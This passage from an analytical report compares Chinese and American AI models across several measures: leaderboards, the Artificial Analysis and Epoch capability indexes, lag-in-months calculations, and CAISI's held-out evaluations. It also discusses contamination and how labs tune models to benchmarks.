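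Labs can also adapt to the voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), one of the studies that Stanford HAI cites in its warning about Arena, found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Picking the best result inflates a score even when the versions are equally good. If a lab enters ten identical versions and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring version will on average be rated about 15 points too high. Further votes should gradually remove that error, but they will not remove the advantage of having picked the version that Arena's visitors prefer.

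Access to voting data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, and showed that training on such data improves results on Arena-style tests. Critics accused Meta of tuning special variants of Llama 4 for the leaderboard, and Meta disputed some of the charges. Gaming is a good reason to distrust small differences on Arena, but these examples all involve American companies and give little reason to think that it favors Chinese models in particular.

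### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, so it doesn't rely on votes or on the benchmark tables that developers publish about their own models. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, calls its index the most popular benchmark for discussing the gap between open and closed models. He objects that a single measure of that gap hides which capabilities the models cover.

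In late 2026 the index was a weighted average of nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights for version 5.0.1:

| Category | Test | Weight | The model's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce spreadsheets, presentations and other files from thousands of business documents |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out office workflows across simulated business software |
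| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode | 15% | Change the code of open-source projects |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench | 10% | Complete practical jobs by typing commands |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Complete scientific computing jobs by typing commands |
| Science | CritPt | 10% | Solve difficult physics problems |
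| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Recall facts without making them up |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer very hard academic questions |

Coding and agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps with software tools, make up 60% of the total. They are FrontierCode, AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and the two command-line tests. Ordinary conversation has no category of its own. The tests are mainly in English, so a model gets no credit for being especially good in Chinese.

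Testing models on long tasks tends to widen the gaps between their scores, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 61% of tasks, while a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 36%. A person comparing single answers from these two models would struggle to tell them apart.

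A change to the index in 2026 shows how much the choice of tests matters. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 60 and Kimi K2.6 at 54. In June the firm introduced version 4.1, which gave more weight to agent tasks, and the same two models scored 55 and 43 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gap had doubled from 6 points to 12.

Grading is another possible source of bias. The judges in AA-Briefcase are all language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three to limit any bias towards a judge's own model family. Any remaining bias of this kind would help American labs, but it cannot be overwhelming, because a Chinese model has come second on AA-Briefcase.

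### Kimi K3.1 Pro from October to December 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 when Moonshot AI launched it on 23 October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* listed the model fourth of 215 rather than second, probably because the firm ranks different settings of the same model separately.

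Six weeks later, on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro at 46 to 47, about 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. The result was quite different from the earlier one because two things had changed, not because Moonshot's model had become worse.

First, Artificial Analysis had replaced the index. The launch score came from version 4.3.2. Version 5, which dropped or revised several tests and added others, came into use around the end of October. EconoTimes does not give a version, but its figures fit the new one. Raschka (2026), who records these scores in a gallery of model designs, keeps the two versions separate because a difference between them can reflect the tests as well as the models. The fall from 55 to 46 or 47 is almost certainly due to the change in tests.

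Second, American labs had released stronger models. Artificial Analysis put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October, five days after Moonshot's launch, although only selected users had access to it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November and took the lead. Artificial Analysis placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November, and a day later reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon had slightly improved on Carbon.

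It is hard to say how much each change contributed, but the effect of one new test can be roughly estimated. Terminal-Bench-Science was not part of version 4.3.2 and counts for 15% of version 5. In the launch results Franzen reported, K3.1 Pro was about 25 points behind Opus 5.5 on a scientific version of Terminal-Bench. If Artificial Analysis got similar results, that difference alone accounts for 3.8 points on the index, more than the gap between the two models in October. The same test would give GPT-6 Astra a 4.5-point advantage over K3.1 Pro, which had been two points ahead of it overall. So the gap would probably have widened even if no American lab had released anything in November.

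The distance between the leader and the best-placed Chinese models in Artificial Analysis's announcements moved up and down through the year:

| Date | Index version | Leader | Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 4 | GPT-5.5: 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro: 54 | 6 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3: 44 | 16 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
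| 23 October | 4.3.2 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | 3 |
| 4 December | 5, probably | About 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46–47 | 11–12 |

The July figures are from Artificial Analysis (2026). In June, when customers temporarily could not use Fable 5, the gap to the best available model, Claude Opus 4.8, was 12 points. The two 3-point gaps came within days of a Moonshot release. In early September, between those two readings, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Moonshot fifth among labs on version 4.2, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Anyone who quotes the index on the day of a Chinese launch is likely to report the gap when it is near its smallest.

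### Where Chinese models came first

Chinese models reached first place in some rankings. The clearest case is web-page coding, where Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took the top position on Arena in July 2026. Visitors to the site compare two working pages built from the same request. They can see which looks better and try the buttons, so they can probably judge web pages better than mathematical proofs. They do not usually check the code for security holes or consider how hard it would be to maintain.

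Moonshot AI's K3 also came second on AA-Briefcase and on the index of another testing firm, Vals AI, but no Chinese model led the overall Artificial Analysis index on any of the dates in the table. On AA-Briefcase, K3 had a combined rating of 1,543, behind Fable 5 at 1,574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,501. It was about level with Fable 5 on the quality of its analysis, at 1,754 against 1,744, but scored well below GPT-5.6 Sol on presentation, which is a little surprising given its success with web pages. It also took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

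### The case for leaderboards

Leaderboards are still useful. Arena's requests come from people who want something done, and they keep changing, so a developer cannot simply memorise the answers. If voters choose a Chinese model's answer 44% of the time without knowing where it came from, they could switch to that model for most everyday purposes and lose little. A company choosing a model for customer service or routine writing may learn more from these votes than from a physics test. The objection that Arena's requests are easy counts in its favour here, because easy requests are a large part of what people use these models for.

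One advantage of the index is that Artificial Analysis tests every model with the same instructions and normally counts only the first attempt, whereas developers' own tables often mix scores from different set-ups. The index's emphasis on coding and office work also matches many of the jobs companies pay most for.

Near parity in quality makes price more important, as Stanford HAI also argues. At launch, K3.1 Pro cost half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. But Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens to complete the index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models, so customers could save much less than the per-token prices suggest.

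## How a score gap is turned into months of lag

Many claims give the gap in months or weeks, but tests produce scores. To convert a score gap into months, an analyst needs a scale that can compare models from different years. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is awkward for this because the firm keeps changing its tests. The main alternative is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

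### Putting models on one scale

Exam boards have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different papers. Item response theory, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes it, is a set of statistical techniques for estimating test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, from the record of who answered what correctly. In its simplest form:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

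Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and three extra units raise it to 95%. Arena uses the same curve for its ratings, with an opposing model in place of the question. A program finds the best-fitting abilities and difficulties in much the same way as for Arena's ratings. It rates a question as hard if only strong test-takers get it right, and gives test-takers higher ability ratings for getting hard questions right.

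Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to whole benchmarks and added a slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and its slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and a model at 142 should score 31%. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 110 and the same slope, the two models should score 98% and 96%. A two-point gap near the top of an easy benchmark can therefore reflect as large a difference in capability as a 19-point gap in the middle of a hard one, which a plain average of scores doesn't account for.

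Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but as on Arena, the program can compare two models with no test in common if other models link them. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since a model that shares few benchmarks with others is hard to place.

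The zero point and unit of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary, as they are on Arena. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. If that still holds, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

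The index has weaknesses that affect the comparison with China. It reduces each model to one number, although Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on coding than their capability scores predicted and worse on a test with images. It also uses each benchmark's average score instead of answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Old scores also change because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in. OpenAI's o3 had 144 points in Epoch's data of October 2025 and 147 in September 2026, although the model had not changed. Google DeepMind, one of the labs in the comparison, paid for the original research and employs two of its five authors, but the code is public, so anyone can rerun it.

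### From points to months

The usual measure is the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier, and it can be much longer. For example, scaling01 put the forward-looking lag behind Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview at 11 months.

A backward-looking lag is ambiguous because the frontier rises in steps, when a lab releases a new record-holder, and a follower's score nearly always falls between two steps. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, has an ECI of 139.7. OpenAI's o1-mini had set a record of 136.6 on 12 September 2024, and o1 had raised it to 142.7 on 17 December. R1's lag is 130 days, or 4.3 months, if measured from o1-mini, the last record-holder it beat, and 34 days, or 1.1 months, if measured from o1, the first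 it did not beat. An analyst who matches a follower to the nearest frontier model has to choose one of these dates or interpolate between them.

The alternative is to fit a trend line. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the models that set records from September 2024 to June 2026, and found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year. With such a line, the calculation is:

lag in years = (trend value today − follower's score) ÷ points gained per year

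The line passed R1's score in mid-November 2024, which makes R1 about 2.2 months behind at release.

scaling01 goes a step further, fitting a second line to the Chinese record-holders and measuring the horizontal distance between the two. This has the advantage of showing whether the lag is growing or shrinking, and it doesn't depend on which lab happened to release a model last week. But the answer depends on the shape of the curve the analyst chooses, and a line smooths over sudden changes. If a new Chinese model is a real leap, the method will treat part of the leap as luck until more models confirm it.

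### Kimi K3 on two indexes

scaling01 applied both methods to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, on two indexes:

| Index | Nearest frontier models | Lag behind each | Lag between trend lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.2 and 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI | GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.4 and 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

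The figures of 1.2 and 1.6 months are the 37 and 49 days that had passed since Anthropic released Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. They fit the claims made that July that the gap had shrunk to weeks. The lag on ECI is about three times as long for the same model on the same day.

The difference comes mainly from what the indexes test. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index was coding and agent tasks, which were K3's strengths. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems that counts towards ECI, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a measure of everyday usefulness and ECI the better measure of general capability. That seems fair, although a company that mainly wants software written could reasonably care more about the shorter lag.

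K3's ECI was still uncertain in July. scaling01 first estimated it at 158.3 from the model's Artificial Analysis score, then at 155.5 from early benchmark results. By September, Epoch's estimate was 157.3, which is still between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is unchanged. But Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and on Epoch's trend line those two scores correspond to lags of about seven and three months. The index is therefore too imprecise to distinguish a four-month lag from a six-month one, though a lag of a few weeks would be hard to reconcile with it.

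### Epoch's averages

A lag calculated on the day of a release describes one model. Epoch has also published averages over longer periods, and each has a different rule for when a follower counts as having caught up:

| Followers | Period | Average lag | Average gap | A follower counts as level if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months | Not given | it is within 1 point |
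| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months, reported as 3 | 7 points | the difference is not statistically significant |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points | it comes out ahead in at least 5% of refits |

For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and counted how long it had been since the leading American model was no better than it. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier during those years was American.

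Chinese models were seven months behind and open-weight models only three over nearly the same period, even though most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Much of the difference is due to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. In July 2024 it scored 129 points, about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, at 130. The best Chinese models scored about 125, so Llama shortened the open-weight lag without affecting the Chinese one. The open-weight calculation also used a more generous rule for ties. The three-month figure therefore doesn't measure China's lag behind the United States, because it partly reflects Meta's work.

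The 14-month maximum also has an unusual cause, which is that the frontier hardly moved during the first year of the period it covers. That period runs from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 caught up with it. When the best scores are barely rising, a small score gap can equal more than a year of lag. DeepSeek-V2 was only about three points below the best American model at its release, a smaller gap than K3's five points in July 2026.

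### Why eight points can be four months

By 2026 frontier scores were rising much faster than 14 points a year. At that rate, the 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models from January to May would have meant a lag of nearly seven months, but Epoch AI reported an average of four.

Most of the difference comes from the rule for ties. Epoch estimates the uncertainty in ECI scores by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of its benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and refitting the index. If an open model beats an older closed one in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. This shortens the lag because an open model can count as matching closed models with somewhat higher scores. The average gap in points has no such allowance. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months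 to six.

Counting small score differences as ties can shorten the measured lag by months. Kimi K2.6, the best open model in Epoch's data at the end of May 2026, had 151.6 points, while the frontier stood at 159.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass K2.6's level, with 153.5 points on 18 November 2025, so by a strict count K2.6 was 6.3 months behind on 28 May. If differences under three points count as ties, K2.6 is level with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2. The lag is then counted from 5 February, when OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models, and falls to 3.7 months, although the score gap is still almost 8 points.

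The remaining difference, between six months and seven, is small enough to come from uneven progress at the frontier. Dividing a gap by 14 points a year assumes that frontier scores rise steadily, but they may have risen more slowly or quickly during the actual look-back period.

Six months is the better estimate of the lag in early 2026. The four-month figure comes from a more recent closed model, which the open models might have matched if the errors in the scores happened to favor them. Epoch also says its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and closed labs do not always release their best models.

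The increase in Epoch's estimate from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap was widening. Epoch changed its method between the two estimates, and the earlier estimate had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

### The latest scores for Chinese models

Epoch's data of 1 September 2026 include all the major Chinese releases up to mid-August, but not the later Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 had the highest score of any Chinese model, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and an August update of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Fable 5 led the index with 162.5.

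The table gives two lags for each model, measured on the day it was announced or released. The shorter lag runs from the first frontier model that scored higher, and the longer one from the last frontier model that scored lower.

| Model | Date | ECI | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7–7.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0–6.4 |
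| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | 8.5–10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 | 4.9–5.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August update | 13 August 2026 | 155.2 | 6.2–8.0 |

R1 came closest to the frontier, although the headlines claimed more for K3. The margins of error overlap, so R1 may not have been closer than K3, but these scores give no sign that Chinese labs were nearer the frontier in the summer of 2026 than in January 2025. For V4, the scores suggest a longer lag than DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months, and fit better with CAISI's estimate of eight months.

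DeepSeek's August update added six points to V4 Pro in under four months, more than the frontier usually gains in that time, but the updated model was still further behind the frontier than K3. The choice of company can affect the estimated lag as much as the choice of method, and "China" in these estimates usually means the best-performing Chinese lab at the time.

### Which day counts

The lags in that table are about as short as they will ever be for those models. A model's score stays roughly the same after release, so its lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one. By 1 September, K3's lag on ECI, counting from GPT-5.4 Pro, had grown from 4.4 months to 5.9.

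Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, separates the lag at release from the lag today. To compare models over several years, he used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a different scale from the same firm's Intelligence Index. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

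Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Counting from Moonshot's announcement on 23 October, when people could already use Kimi through the company's service, the lag was 52 days. By 3 December, the date of Raschka's count, it was 93 days. All three numbers are correct, but the announcement is the better starting point for comparing what the labs can do. The date of the weights matters more to someone who wants to run the model privately, and the December figure best describes the lag on that date.

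Raschka put R1 at 130 days behind the frontier on release. OpenAI had released o1-preview 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024, so by this measure R1 matched the preview, although DeepSeek compared it with the finished o1. K3 was 95 days behind at release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. The leading Chinese open model was thus about three months closer to the frontier than the leading American one.

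In the same count, the lag in months was again out of proportion to the gap in points. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368, K3.1 Pro had 337 and Ergo had 323. The 31 points between Fable 5.2 and K3.1 Pro correspond to 93 days, but the 14 points between K3.1 Pro and Ergo correspond to 84. The frontier rose slowly over the summer and quickly in the autumn, so K3.1 Pro's three-month lag represented a much larger capability gap than a three-month lag had earlier in the year.

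Raschka's lags at release fall from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, but on ECI the lag was longer for K3 than for R1. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point, since R1's lag on ECI is also 130 days if counted from the last frontier model it had outscored. But K3 was at least 4.4 months behind on ECI and only about three months behind on the Progress Index, and no choice of starting point removes that difference. Whether the best Chinese models were getting closer to the frontier therefore depends on which set of tests one trusts.

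### The forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026, a chart circulating on Twitter showed the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the line of best fit and found that the lag would reach zero on about 3 December 2026, the date on which Raschka later happened to make his count.

The gap did not reach zero. On the Progress Index, the best open model was 93 days behind that day. On the Intelligence Index, which Dborin had used, EconoTimes put K3.1 Pro about 11 to 12 points below the leading closed models on 4 December. Ergo, the open-weight model released closest to the date, was nearly six months behind. The forecast had briefly looked less far-fetched in the autumn, when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro and Artificial Analysis expected the release of its weights to cut the gap between the best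 open and closed models from 12 points to 3. By the time the weights were out, Artificial Analysis had changed its tests and Google had released a stronger model.

Dborin did not believe the forecast either. The same article repeats the calculation for 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had run and averages the results. The average lag stayed almost flat throughout, at just under five months. Much of the fall in the lag on the main index came from coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other tests, the lag had grown moderately.

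This also explains why the straight line was a poor guide. A shrinking lag in coding could lower the average by a year or more, but only once. After that lag had fallen to a month or two, it could fall little further unless open models overtook closed ones, and the lags on other tests were growing. The flat line has held up better than the falling one, although an average over 18 benchmarks counts an obscure test as much as one that matters to millions of users.

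scaling01 made similar projections in July, with K3 included and for Chinese models specifically. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Chinese trend line overtakes the American one in late 2027. On ECI the lines never cross. A crossing date that moves by a year, or disappears, with a change of index is not much of a forecast.

### Catching up by era

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, object to any long trend line. They argue that each benchmark belongs to a particular period, because labs compete on it until the best models score near the top and then move on to something harder. They therefore divided the history of language models into three eras, chose a few benchmarks for each, and ran most of the tests themselves. Within each era, they set the best result on each benchmark to 100 points, scaled the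 other results to match, and gave every benchmark equal weight in the average. They wanted to know how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model.

In the first era, up to 2024, the tests were simple word problems, short programs and general knowledge. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, while the first serious open challenger, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 39.9. Open models caught up only in July 2024, with Llama 3.1 405B. The second era began with the release of o1-preview in September 2024. R1 started 12.1 points behind it, and DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 closed the gap 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In the third era, the tests focus on agents. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

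Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era, a pattern they call "remarkably consistent". The speedup is plausible, but three eras are very few, and the halving depends on which model starts the third. Starting with Opus 4.5 gives 4.8 months, a little over half of the second era's 8.5. Starting with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, gives six months, a fall of less than a third. They chose Opus 4.5 because most experts see it as the model that made agents reliable.

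The measure also shows only how soon open models match a fixed target, the model that opened an era. By then, the leading labs have usually released better models. R1's update matched o1-preview in May 2025, when o3 was already on sale. Open models can therefore match each target quickly and still never close the gap with the leaders. SemiAnalysis describes the gap as cyclical, reopening each time a closed lab finds something new.

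Their own experience is a further reason for caution about the composite score. They write that K3 may score higher than Fable 5, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and largely to the limits of benchmarks, especially public ones, because developers can build training exercises that closely resemble the test.

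## What tests with unpublished questions found

Anyone can read the questions in most public benchmarks, and often the answers, which is one reason SemiAnalysis distrusted its own composite score for Kimi K3. American and British government testers, and some independent groups, have tested Chinese models on questions that developers could not study in advance. The models were usually further behind on these questions than on public benchmarks.

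### How public benchmarks overstate a model

Contamination is the simplest problem. People copy benchmark questions and solutions into web pages, forums and code repositories, so a developer who collects trillions of tokens of text will collect some of them too. A model that has seen an answer often enough can reproduce it without being able to solve the problem. If a model can solve 60% of a test's problems and has also memorised the answers to a quarter of the test, spread evenly over easy and hard problems, it will score 25% + 75% × 60% = 70%. Developers try to filter test questions out of their training text, but a search for exact matches misses reworded or translated questions.

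Tuning to a test is harder to call cheating. Once developers routinely report a benchmark when they launch models, they write practice tasks in the same style and tend to keep whichever version of a model scores higher. The model does get better at such tasks, but the improvement may not carry over to work that looks different. The industry calls this "benchmaxxing". Clark wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, that Kimi K3 had some brittleness that suggested it. He gave no test results to support this, and he is a co-founder of Anthropic, although in the same item he credited Moonshot AI with shortening the gap. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thought that K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. He estimated that it was at least four months behind the closed frontier, and his best guess was six.

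Developers also choose which results to publish. A lab can run 50 benchmarks and publish only its 20 best results without misreporting any of them. American labs do this too, so it distorts the measured gap only if Chinese labs do it more or gain more from it.

In a held-out benchmark, the tester keeps the questions private and publishes only the scores. Models can't have memorised the answers, and developers can't tune them for particular questions, though developers can still train them on similar tasks. Testers can run open-weight models on their own machines, so the questions never reach the developer, but they have to send the questions to an outside service to test closed models. Any leak is therefore more likely to help the American labs.

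### The first two CAISI evaluations

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI published its first results on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks, including some public ones and some private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

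In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and published the results alongside those of the earlier models. All scores are percentages:

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
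| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

When Moonshot launched K2 Thinking, it reported a higher score than GPT-5's on Humanity's Last Exam. In CAISI's evaluation, K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one of eight tests. CAISI described it as only a modest improvement on V3.1, "in particular" in cybersecurity and mathematics. That is an odd reading of the table, because the model's largest gains were 14 points on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, and about 7 on each mathematics test. It gained nothing on Cybench, another cybersecurity test.

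R1's scores show that an outside tester can get a different result from the developer for mundane reasons. DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1 on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and CAISI's figure is almost the same. On SWE-bench Verified, however, DeepSeek reported 49.2%, nearly twice CAISI's figure. Contamination need not be the cause, because a software repair depends on the harness as well as the model's answer, while a multiple-choice science question needs only an answer. CAISI has noted that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, harness and token limits.

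Most of the tests in the table are well-known and public. CAISI ran them itself, so the results didn't depend on what developers chose to report, but it could do little about contamination.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, a week after the model's release. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains, including two held-out benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and has not published it. The model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and its score depends on how many hidden checks the new version passes. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of abstract reasoning puzzles. CAISI used a set that the foundation calls "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the questions.

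| Domain | Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 32% | 71% | 46% |
| Software | PortBench | Held out | 44% | 78% | 60% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | Public | 74% | 81% | 79% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 79% | 72% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | Public | 90% | 96% | 91% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 46% | 79% | 63% |
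| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Public | 96% | 99% | 94% |
| All | Combined score | | 800 | 1,260 | 999 |

DeepSeek's own figures made V4 look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

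The choice of tests could easily produce a difference of that size. V4's average is 2 points below GPT-5.5's on the three mathematics tests and 35 points below it on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. A developer could publish either set of results accurately. DeepSeek's technical report included none of the three tests on which V4 did worst.

Secrecy by itself does not explain the pattern. V4's largest deficit, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose questions are public, though CAISI estimated V4's score there from a sample of the tasks. The mathematics tests also leave little room to tell strong models apart when all three score above 90%. The software tests come closest to a fair comparison between public and held-out questions. V4 was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from public code repositories, and 34 points behind on PortBench, whose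 questions are held out. The two tests use different tasks, so this doesn't prove contamination or tuning, but either would produce a difference like this.

### What 460 points mean

CAISI calculated the combined scores with item response theory, and gave each of the five domains equal weight. As with Arena's ratings, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of success. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points:

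ratio of odds = 10^(460/400) ≈ 14

If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. V4's odds are 9 ÷ 14, or about 0.64 to 1, so it would solve the task about 39% of the time. The margins of error on the two scores give a range of roughly 34% to 45%. The difference is smaller on easy tasks, where 99% for GPT-5.5 would mean 88% for V4, and much more serious on hard ones, where 50% for GPT-5.5 would mean about 7% for V4.

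Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so their average scores show a less dramatic gap than this. If a test were split evenly between those kinds of easy and hard tasks, GPT-5.5 would average about 75% and V4 about 47%, not far from their real scores on PortBench.

V4's results were more uneven than its combined score shows. Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead, which by the same arithmetic should give it about three times V4's odds on any given task, but V4 scored higher on four of the nine tests. Weighting domains equally also gives a lot of influence to those with only one test. V4 did badly on the only cybersecurity test and the only abstract reasoning test, and these two results probably made up two-fifths of its combined score.

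A large gap in points sometimes amounted to a lag of only a few months. V4 scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, 33 points below GPT-5.5, but American models had first passed 40% in November 2025, so V4 was about five months behind on that test.

### GLM-5.2

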